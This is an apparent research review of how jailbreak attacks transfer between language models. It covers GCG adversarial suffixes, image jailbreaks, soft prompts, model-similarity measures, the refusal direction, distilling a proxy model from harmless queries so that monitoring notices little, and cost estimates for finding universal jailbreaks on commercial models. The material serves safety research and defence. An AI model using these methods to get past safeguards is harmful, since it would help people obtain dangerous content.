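Researchers attacked language models with optimised text before chatbots were in wide use. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) defined a universal trigger as a sequence of tokens that makes a model give a particular prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. In one task, models had to recognise whether one sentence follows from another, and triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where it does. Other triggers made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce racist text after passages unrelated to race.

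Wallace and colleagues optimised the triggers with white-box access to one model and reported that the triggers transferred to other models on every task tested. The results also confirmed that models for the sentence-pair task relied on biases in the dataset, which fits the idea of predictive but fragile features. None of these attacks involved getting past refusal training.

### The suffixes of 2023

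Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots trained to refuse. Their search method, called GCG, looks for the suffix *s* that minimises

Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*<sub>m</sub>(*q*<sub>i</sub> + *s*),

where the sums run over the source models *m* and a set of harmful requests *q*<sub>i</sub>, and *L*<sub>m</sub> is the loss of model *m* on an answer that begins by agreeing to help. The sum over requests favours a universal suffix, and the sum over models favours one that transfers.

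The researchers optimised the suffixes using 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot. For one suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They tested the suffixes on 388 new requests. The table gives the attack success rate on five commercial models, all long since replaced.

| Added to each request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
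| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Several suffixes tried separately | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

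In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of the suffixes worked, so the attacker gets several attempts. The paper's overview gives somewhat higher figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 87.9% and 53.6%. The row for Vicuna alone reports the better of two suffixes on each target, so the suffix was selected using the target's own results. PaLM 2's answers varied at random, so the researchers took eight for each request and counted a success if any one was harmful. They set the GPT and Claude models to give deterministic answers.

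The fourth row is the clearest test of exact transfer because it uses one fixed suffix. That suffix raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 47.4%, even though GPT-3.5 tokenizes text differently from the source models, but it barely worked on Claude 2. Transfer therefore varied widely between commercial models, even between two from the same company.

Adding the Guanaco models as source models made the attack far more effective on Claude 1 but slightly less effective on GPT-4. Joining three suffixes helped against GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to parse the longer input and returned a request for clarification.

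Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, which may help explain the high rate on GPT-3.5. If so, Vicuna was a proxy like those Papernot and colleagues built from a company's answers, except that someone else had already built it.

### Suffixes that failed to transfer

Zou and colleagues described transfer as pervasive across the models they studied. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that claim on 13 open models and a few they fine-tuned themselves. They ran the same search on 21 sources, each a single model or a small group of models, and made three suffixes per source, 63 in all.

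They replaced the 2023 study's phrase-matching judge with Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels answers harmful or harmless. They also subtracted the success rate without the suffix, so the figures below are rises in percentage points. Their main transfer tests reused the 25 requests used to make the suffixes, which should have favoured the attack.

Six of the 13 models had preference training for safety, in which developers adjust a model using comparisons between better and worse answers. The others had learned mostly through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Suffixes made on the source groups from the 2023 study produced no average rise on three of the preference-trained models, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a version of Starling-7B. Optimising suffixes on preference-trained models did not help either. Those made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama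 2 Chat failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa.

Some suffixes did transfer to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, neither of which had preference training. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted them, even though it had no preference training either. With the old phrase-matching judge, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on results from commercial models because a company may have patched its model against known suffixes or added filters that outsiders can't see.

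Preference training is hard to treat as the whole explanation, because OpenAI had also used it on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's link to Vicuna is another possible explanation, but imitating a target's answers is evidently not always enough to make a model a useful proxy. Meade and colleagues had fine-tuned one of the 21 source models from the base version of Llama 2, using answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, yet almost nothing transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat from any source.

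Some of the failures are weak evidence about transfer because the suffixes barely worked on the model they were made for. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average. The researchers stopped each search after 24 hours, and a longer or better search might have found stronger suffixes. However, the search broke Vicuna quickly, and the suffixes it found there still failed on the preference-trained models.

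The fine-tuned models looked safe only when tested with plain requests. The imitator of Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to an average of just 0.2% of these requests across five test sets, compared with about 1% for the preference-trained Starling model. But the search broke the imitator much faster, so a developer who measured only refusals of plain requests would have misjudged which model was more resistant to attack.

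### Why one suffix can serve many requests

Suffixes that broke the fine-tuned models usually worked on new requests too, even on topics that the 25 requests used to make them didn't cover. However, these suffixes transferred badly to other models.

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offered an early explanation of universality. It found that a trigger lay closest to the harmful text it was optimised to produce, and to other text with a similar meaning. A string that looks like nonsense to a person may therefore affect the model as a meaningful harmful passage would. The paper left transfer between models as an open problem.

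*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that, across 350 GCG suffixes and 30 harmful requests, the more universal suffixes hijacked attention more strongly. At each position in a text, a language model uses attention to combine information from earlier positions. A suffix hijacks attention when it has an outsized influence on the tokens that mark where the model's answer should begin. The pattern also held among attempts that the model refused, so it was not merely a side effect of successful jailbreaks.

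This may explain why the wording of the request matters so little, since the rest of the prompt has less influence when the suffix has so much. It would explain transfer only if the same suffix also dominated attention in the target model, which is not guaranteed because attention depends on each model's own weights.

### Images that worked only on their source models

Many language models now accept pictures. These vision-language models commonly use a vision network to turn the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connector network to convert those into a form the language model can process alongside the user's words. Pictures are easier to optimise than text, and altered images transferred well between classifiers, so one might have expected them to transfer between vision-language models too.

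Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that images optimised to jailbreak vision-language models mostly did not transfer to other models. They ran experiments on more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built themselves. They optimised each image to make the attacked model give harmful answers to a whole set of requests. They measured success by the loss on the intended harmful answers and by Claude 3 Opus's ratings of how harmful and how helpful each answer was.

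Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually within 500 steps. Images optimised on a single model did not transfer to any other, even when the two models shared a vision network or a language model. Each image optimised on one of three groups of eight models jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it.

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for easier conditions and found some partial exceptions:

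- **Extra training data.** They took models that started from identical weights and trained some of them on additional data. An image made on the model without the extra data raised the Claude score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The source model scored about 87.5%.
- **Later versions of one model.** An image made after one pass through the training data still had some effect on slightly later versions. After three passes the score was about 40%, when it would have been about 30% without an attack.
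- **A group of close relatives.** Attacking eight models very similar to the target brought the score close to the maximum for most targets.

Even the group attack failed on one closely related model. Its developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, whereas they had trained the other models in a single stage. This suggests that the connector strongly affects whether an image transfers.

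The paper's tentative explanation is that the search has too many possible images to choose from. A suffix of 20 tokens from a list of 160,000 has about 10<sup>104</sup> possible values, while an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour channels has about 10<sup>1,900,000</sup>. The search can therefore find an image that exploits a different quirk in each of eight models without finding a weakness they share. This would explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

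But the size of the space can't be the whole explanation. The classifiers that Liu and colleagues attacked also took large images, and attacking four of them at once produced changes that worked on a fifth.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Members of the same group later proposed an explanation for why text and classifier attacks transferred while image jailbreaks did not (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*). They distinguish attacks in data space, which alter an input that both models receive, from attacks in representation space, which alter the numbers inside one model. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, while representation-space attacks usually can't unless the two models arrange their representations in nearly the same way.

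They illustrate this with a simple network that turns an input *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*) and multiplies it by a list of weights *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*).

Now rotate every representation, and rotate the weights to compensate. The new network gives exactly the same output for every input, so any change to the input has exactly the same effect on both networks. An attacker who adds *δ* directly to the representation gets a different result. The output of the original network changes by *w* · *δ*, while the output of the rotated network changes by

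*w* · (*Qδ*),

where *Q* is the matrix that describes the rotation. If the attacker has chosen the best *δ* for the original network, the fraction of the effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. For a random rotation this averages zero. Its typical size is about √(2/(π*H*)), where *H* is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, that is about 1.2% of the original effect, and half the time it pushes the output in the wrong direction. The chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion.

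This is the cosine rule for gradients again, applied inside the model. The proof assumes two idealised networks that compute identical functions and differ by a random rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models do neither, so they looked for the same pattern in trained models.

In one experiment, adversarial changes to pixels transferred well between ten image classifiers of identical design trained from different random starting points. Changes to the representations at a later layer worked on the attacked classifiers but hardly at all on others. Changes to the representations at the first layer sometimes transferred.

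The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of 80 embeddings that the search can set to any values, including ones that match no real token. The experiments covered eight models, grouped by embedding length, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model were overwhelmingly ineffective on the others. The attack was also unreliable on the source models, so these failures are weaker evidence that soft prompts don't transfer.

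The soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model. The researchers made these versions by fine-tuning the model on three datasets and saving copies along the way. The versions' representations of the same text were very similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

Gupta and colleagues made the most useful comparison, using 16 vision-language models from the collection that had supplied most of the models in the image experiments. They optimised text suffixes on two models at a time and tested them on the other 14 without any image. Success rates on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%. Images had failed to transfer between models of this kind, so weak safety training in the target models can't by itself explain why the text suffixes succeeded.

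Gupta and colleagues conclude that images behave like representation-space attacks because each connector translates them differently. To support this, they optimised a change to the connector's output, using only the language model that follows it, and found that the change transferred. An ordinary user can't alter that output directly, so the result helps locate the obstacle to transfer but doesn't give attackers a practical method.

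The conclusion does not fit the paper's own definition of a data-space attack. Two vision-language models receive the same pixels, just as two image classifiers do, so an altered picture is a data-space attack, and calling it a representation-space attack is an analogy. The more defensible claim is that models respond similarly to text because they have learned from similar text, while their connectors make them respond differently to unusual pixel patterns. A picture could then transfer if it used something that most vision-language models have learned to recognise.

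### Newer claims about images

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) claim to have made such a picture using only one source model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They required the picture to keep working when moved, rotated or resized, and rewarded answers with the intended meaning rather than one exact wording. The finished picture contained letter-like shapes. Vision-language models learn to read text in pictures, so Cui and colleagues argue that the shapes are cues that many models recognise. The altered images in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* also contained legible fragments of words.

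They also changed the wording of the requests, so some of the success may not come from the picture. They tested this by removing parts of the attack. The table gives average success rates, as scored by a language model, on four open models that the search had not used. SafeBench and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests. The averages without an attack come from the paper's results for each model.

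| Attack | SafeBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 6% |
| Changed wording, no picture | 41% | 25% |
| Changed wording, picture made without constraints | 52% | 30% |
| Changed wording, finished picture | 72% | 58% |

The picture clearly had an effect of its own, and most of it depended on the constraints. The picture made without constraints worked about as well as the finished one or better on the source model, but it transferred less well to other models. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that an unrestricted search fits the source model too closely. Cui and colleagues also found that an older method succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests on its source model but only 5% on average on other models, about the same as with no attack.

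The averages combine very different results from the four targets. On LLaVA-1.6, the changed wording alone succeeded on 91% of AdvBench requests, and adding the picture raised this to only 93%. On GLM-4.1V, the wording alone had almost no effect, and the full attack succeeded 30% of the time. The quality of the answers also varied, with average StrongREJECT scores of 0.79 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.19 for GLM-4.1V.

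Transfer to commercial models was weaker. The success rate rose from 26% to about 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. The paper calls the attack highly effective on these systems, with an average success rate of 32%, but the average was 20% without any attack. All three were small, inexpensive models, and the researchers had left out the most harmful requests. The result shows that a universal image can transfer to some extent, but it is little evidence of how well one would work on a leading model.

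The more recent *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests larger commercial models. It reports success rates about 25 percentage points higher on GPT-5.6 and 27 points higher on Gemini 3.1 Pro than those of FigStep, an older attack that writes the harmful instruction inside the picture. For each target model, the method trains two small classifiers on the model's responses to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the model will refuse, and the other predicts whether its answer will be harmful.

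Because the attacker used the target to build the attack, the results don't show transfer in the strict sense. They suggest that someone who can query a recent model many times can improve an image attack on it. Zhang and colleagues list poor transfer between models as a continuing limitation of jailbreak images.

The same study found that successful images can be connected through others that also work. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers tested 21 points on the straight line between two successful images, and only 12 worked. When they optimised a curved path between the images, all 21 points worked. A defender who blocks one successful image therefore leaves many others available. The path was found on only one model, though, and an image can have many neighbours that work on its source model but not on any other.

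### When an optimised attack transfers

For text, transfer seems to depend most on the target's defences. Suffixes transfer fairly often to models that have learned to refuse only by imitation, but seldom to open models with preference training. GPT-3.5 is the main exception, and nobody has convincingly explained why. In Gupta and colleagues' suffix tests, transfer was also somewhat stronger when the source and target had the same underlying language model, while sharing a vision network made little difference.

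Adversarial images and soft prompts usually transfer only between closely related models, such as two versions of the same model. Optimising them against several models helps if those models closely resemble the target, but otherwise may not help at all. Images built around patterns that many models can recognise can transfer to less similar models, though their effect on commercial models has so far been modest.

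Cui and colleagues found that their adversarial image generally transferred better from a larger source model and to a smaller target. It transferred less well from LLaVA-1.6, which they attribute to that model's weak safety training. An attack may succeed on such a model without overcoming much resistance, and so may fail on a model that resists more.

Finally, the attacker must avoid overfitting the attack to the source models. Zou and colleagues found that a suffix could transfer less well after the full 500 search steps than after fewer, even though the loss on the source models was still falling. An attacker who sees only the source models cannot directly tell when to stop.

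## Similarity between models as a predictor of transfer

If similarity between models matters for jailbreaks in general, as it did for adversarial images and soft prompts, researchers could measure it to predict how well jailbreaks will transfer between two models before trying any. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this idea on text jailbreaks. The revised version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), makes the stronger claim that transfer results from how models represent text rather than from fragile safety training.

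### Strength and success

The researchers used 20 models with downloadable weights: seven from Meta's Llama 3 series, seven from Google's Gemma series and six from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series. The models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters and formed 380 ordered pairs of source and target.

Every model received the same 10,329 prompts, which combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests. The strategies included role-plays, appeals to authority, ciphers and suffixes that other researchers had optimised on older models. Angell and colleagues did not use any of the 20 models to build these prompts. The source in each pair is the model whose results they used to predict the other's, so this part of the study measures whether the same prompts tend to work on both.

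Each model answered each prompt ten times, which produced about two million answers. GPT-4o-mini scored them from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT rubric. From the ten scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub> the researchers calculated two quantities:

strength = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub>) / 10

success = max(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>10</sub>)

If a model refuses nine times and gives a full answer once, the prompt has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. The study used strength for the source model because it shows how reliably a prompt works, and success for the target model because one harmful answer may be all an attacker needs. A success of at least 0.5 counted as a jailbreak.

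For about a quarter of the prompts, the best and worst of the ten answers differed by 0.75 or more, so a study that takes one answer per prompt could easily misjudge those prompts. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that even ten answers were far too few to catch rare failures.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two models' representations are hard to compare directly. The lists of numbers may have different lengths, and the tenth number in one model has no particular connection to the tenth in another. Angell and colleagues used a measure from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that models trained in different ways are converging on similar representations of the world. The measure compares which texts each model places close together:

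1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions, taken here from a public collection called Alpaca.
2. Record each model's representation at the last token of each instruction, four-fifths of the way through its layers.
3. For each instruction, list the *k* other instructions whose representations are nearest. The researchers set *k* to 100.
4. Check how far the two models' lists agree.

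Let *G*<sub>A</sub> be the set of all pairs of an instruction and one of its neighbours in model A, and *G*<sub>B</sub> the same for model B. Then

overlap = |*G*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>B</sub>| / |*G*<sub>A</sub> ∪ *G*<sub>B</sub>|,

which is the number of pairs that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose *k* were 3, and for some instruction model A listed neighbours 1, 2 and 3 while model B listed 2, 3 and 4. They would share two neighbours out of four, an overlap of 0.5.

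If the lists share *s* neighbours on average, the overlap equals *s* / (2*k* − *s*). With *k* at 100, an overlap of 0.28 means about 44 shared neighbours and an overlap of 0.42 means about 59. Two random lists would share one neighbour, for an overlap of about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5 between different models.

Unlike a comparison of gradients, the measure works even when models have different token lists. It is also unaffected by rotating a model's representations. In the rotated network that Gupta and colleagues described, every instruction would keep its neighbours, so the overlap would be 1, even though attacks on the representations would usually fail to transfer. Neighbour overlap is therefore a sensible measure for text attacks but a poor one for soft prompts.

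### What the overlap predicted

For each pair, the researchers measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They averaged the scores for the two directions of each pair, which leaves 190 distinct values.

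No pair of models with high overlap had a low score, but some pairs with low overlap had high scores. High overlap is therefore a reason to expect two models to share jailbreaks, but low overlap is only weak evidence that they don't. Angell described the correlation between overlap and score as loose.

The correlation was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. But only six of their models were that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. I wouldn't rely much on a trend line fitted to so few related points.

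The score measures only ranking, so it can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. Suppose 500 of 1,000 prompts are strong on the source and only ten work on the target. If those ten are the strongest on the source, the score is a perfect 1, even though only 2% of the strong prompts transferred. Two models can also get a high score without being especially similar. If some prompts work on nearly every model and others are too garbled to work on any, strength on one model will predict success on another. That may be why some dissimilar pairs scored well.

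Another complication is that in 57 of the 190 pairs, both models came from the same family, and these pairs tended to have the highest overlap. Models in a family often share training data, and developers sometimes train one on another's answers. The models may well share refusal training too, in which case similar safeguards, rather than overlap itself, could explain the transfer. Angell acknowledged in the talk that overlap might only be a proxy for the actual cause.

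The researchers also measured overlap at a single layer, which they chose because it predicted transfer best, so the result probably looks somewhat better than it would on a new set of models. *One Leak Away* (2025) offers some support for the result in a narrower setting. It reports that a base model's representations predict, with substantial accuracy, which jailbreaks will transfer to models fine-tuned from it.

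All 20 models date from 2024 and process only text. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the overlap for today's leading commercial models, because it requires access to their internal representations.

### Making one model resemble another

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by trying to make models more similar. They used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. The student served as the source model and the teacher as the target. Qwen 2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B, while Llama 3.2 3B learned from Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, so the teacher and student always came from different model families.

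Each student learned from its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The researchers never sent the teacher a harmful request. They added 5,120 refusals to the training data, which the student had written beforehand, because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless.

Overlap rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. It rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma teacher and its student, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Distilling between two models of the same family had almost no effect. The instructions used to measure overlap came from the same Alpaca collection as the training data, so part of the rise may be specific to those instructions.

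The first test of transfer reused the 10,329 fixed prompts. The researchers selected the prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold, then averaged those prompts' success scores on the teacher. This average rose during distillation for all three pairs. The gains were largest for the biggest models, though Angell called the gains overall "a little bit marginal".

Average transfer rose because distillation changed which prompts counted as strong on the student. The prompts and the teacher stayed the same, so no prompt became more effective against the teacher. For example, one well-known role-play had a strength of nearly 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but worked poorly on its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. After distillation, Qwen resisted it much better. A prompt like this counts as a failed transfer at first and later drops out of the calculation, which raises the average. The distilled student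 is a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses, which is useful to an attacker choosing among existing jailbreaks.

In the second test, the researchers used GCG to optimise new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. Suffixes made on the distilled students transferred better for every pair and at every threshold. According to Angell, the improvement was marginal for the smallest pair and around 50% or more for the larger ones. The researchers again counted only the suffixes that worked on the student, so selection may explain some of this gain too.

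As with the proxies that Papernot and colleagues trained, this isn't strictly transfer. But the requests are all harmless, so a company monitoring for suspicious ones would have little to notice.

The experiment is good evidence that training a student to imitate its teacher's harmless answers makes it a better proxy, but weaker evidence that representation overlap is the reason, because distillation changes many things at once. The student may also pick up the teacher's habits, including refusing some of the same requests. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of effect, in which a student trained only on harmless data acquires unwanted behaviour from its teacher. When a listener at the talk asked whether Qwen's new resistance came from its Llama teacher or merely from extra training, Angell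 replied that there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

A useful control would be to distil the same student from an unrelated third model. If suffixes then transferred to the original target just as well, resemblance to that target could not explain the transfer. Transfer also did not rise at the same pace as overlap, which leaves room for doubt. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured overlap at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

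Nor does imitation always produce a useful proxy, as Meade and colleagues' imitator of Llama-2-7B-Chat showed.

### Role-plays, ciphers and two failures of training

The revised version of the study also compares kinds of jailbreak. Persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character or otherwise appeal to it in ordinary language, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request by encoding or altering its letters. Angell and colleagues explain that ordinary language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers depend on one model's quirks.

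There may be simpler explanations. A cipher only works if the model can decipher it, and Angell described a typical failure in which the model misunderstood the disguised request and gave a harmless answer. Such an attack may fail to transfer because the target isn't capable enough, whatever its safeguards. Personas were also the most successful jailbreaks overall, so they should succeed on both of two models more often even if the models aren't especially similar. Some personas also transfer poorly. The role-play that worked so well on Qwen 2.5 7B was very effective on only about three to six of the 20 models.

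*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an older explanation of the difference, attributing jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak creates a situation in which the model can't do both. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns many skills from its general training, but safety training covers only some of the situations in which it can use them. For instance, a model may be able to read an encoded harmful request without having learned to refuse it.

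In Wei and colleagues' terms, most personas seem to exploit competing objectives, while ciphers are a standard case of mismatched generalisation. Nearly every chatbot has to balance helpfulness against refusal, but chatbots differ in which encodings they can read and where their safety training has gaps. Wei and colleagues' account therefore also gives reason to expect personas to transfer better than ciphers.

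Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reveal a deeper flaw in models' representations, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise. Their evidence is compatible with both explanations, because two models that represent text similarly and learn to refuse from similar examples will probably end up with the same gaps in what they refuse. Wei and colleagues explain why a model has a weakness, and similarity between models helps predict which others will share it.

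### The refusal direction

Neighbour overlap describes a pair of models in general terms and doesn't identify what a jailbreak changes inside them. A more specific candidate comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's representations of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

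They then removed this direction from each representation *x* as the model worked:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*,

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to a length of 1. With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added *r* instead, the models refused harmless ones. They also found that an adversarial suffix reduced the component of the representation along this direction.

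This suggests that a suffix found on one model could work on another if it also pushes the second model's representation away from its refusal direction, even though that direction has different numerical values in each model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found three quantities that correlated strongly with transfer: how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix, how far the suffix pushes the representation away from that direction, and how far it moves the representation perpendicular to it. Similarity in meaning between requests was a much weaker predictor.

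The first two quantities fit the single-direction account and help explain why strong jailbreaks transfer better. The third complicates that account, because movement at right angles to the refusal direction shouldn't matter if that direction alone controlled refusal. It is also uncertain how many mechanisms jailbreaks exploit. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) suggests that different types of jailbreak may exploit the same one, while Angell thought that personas and optimised suffixes might work differently.

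The refusal direction also shows a limit of the overlap measure. A listener at the talk pointed out that a Llama model would represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different things. Angell agreed that one could construct such a counterexample, but argued that harmless text makes for a harder test, so a correlation found with it is more impressive. That is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but all 20 models had received safety training, so the study never tested overlap on pairs with very different safeguards.

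### Predicting weakness from answers alone

For a commercial model, outsiders usually have only its answers to go on. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used answers to map 82 models from 24 providers, including older commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sent every model the same prompts and used a separate program to convert each answer into a list of numbers. The distance between two models depends on how much their answers differ across *m* prompts:

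distance = ‖*μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>‖ / √*m*,

where *μ*<sub>A</sub> and *μ*<sub>B</sub> collect the two models' average answers in numerical form. The researchers turned these distances into a map and estimated a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of models near it.

The researchers tested the method on 79 of the models, repeatedly using 50 to make predictions about the other 29. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, their combined method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. The map accounted for only part of this result. It scored 0.87 by itself, and at 50 prompts the combined method gave 84% of the weight to the success rate measured directly on those prompts. The map helped most when the researchers could send five prompts or fewer.

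A map built from harmless prompts was about as informative as one built from a typical category of harmful prompts. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that how a model handles harmless text carries information about its vulnerability to jailbreaks. The main results used a phrase-matching judge. A language-model judge, applied to a smaller set of prompts, gave success rates that correlated with the main results at 0.86.

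Helm and colleagues predict how often a model fails overall, not whether attacks transfer between two models. Two neighbours on the map might each fail on 30% of prompts without failing on the same ones. More surprisingly, instructions and examples that reduced jailbreaks on one model also tended to help models near it on the map. Choosing a defence this way worked 4.1% better than borrowing one from a model by the same provider. Defences developed on three well-chosen models were enough to cover the population, so similarity between models can save work for defenders as well as attackers.

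### The case for external filters

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as Constitutional Classifiers. They argue that an attacker can always distil a closer proxy, and that strengthening the safeguards in the target's weights cannot fix this. Developers can also inspect and update external classifiers without retraining the model.

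The researchers never hardened a target and repeated the attack, so the experiments don't show that stronger training would fail. They didn't test any filters either. A filter fine-tuned from a language model may represent text much as the model it protects does, but whether it shares that model's weaknesses would need to be tested directly.

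## The same jailbreaks tried on many models

Similarity between models predicts transfer only loosely, so several groups have measured transfer directly by running the same attacks on many models. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, ran the largest recent comparison of leading commercial models, testing seven models from four companies in June and July 2026. Other groups have compared open models, used the same poems to attack 25 systems, or invited the public to attack AI agents in competitions.

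### Sixty-seven techniques and four leading models

The FAR.AI tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) use 67 jailbreak techniques, collected mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a story, and 21 strengthen an attack, for example with a false claim of authority. Another 17 disguise the text by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages. Each attack combines one of the 23 request-carrying techniques with a selection of the others, giving more than 100 million possible combinations.

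The researchers tested 1,500 combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) built the other 500 from techniques that had worked well. Nobody adjusted a combination in response to a model's answers.

They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half had an openly harmful purpose. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three stages:

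1. Try each combination on eight requests per domain, and keep it for that model and domain if it works on at least four.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, and again keep those that work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that works on at least 75% of them, or 54 requests, is a universal jailbreak.

The table gives the results for the newest model from each company. A combination counts once if it was universal in at least one domain.

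| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert's experience made the attacks much stronger, but the expert doesn't seem to have found different weaknesses. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains, random combinations nearly always did best where the expert's did best (rank correlation 0.93).

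Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer versions were not always more resistant. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in each of the other four domains.

### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 figures are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply that FAR.AI spent only about $3,700 searching for jailbreaks on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

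An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagined an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four work, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests until one passes. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried,

with a correction for combinations that are nearly copies of one another. Leaving biology aside, this gives $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skips the short first test would pay about five to eleven times as much.

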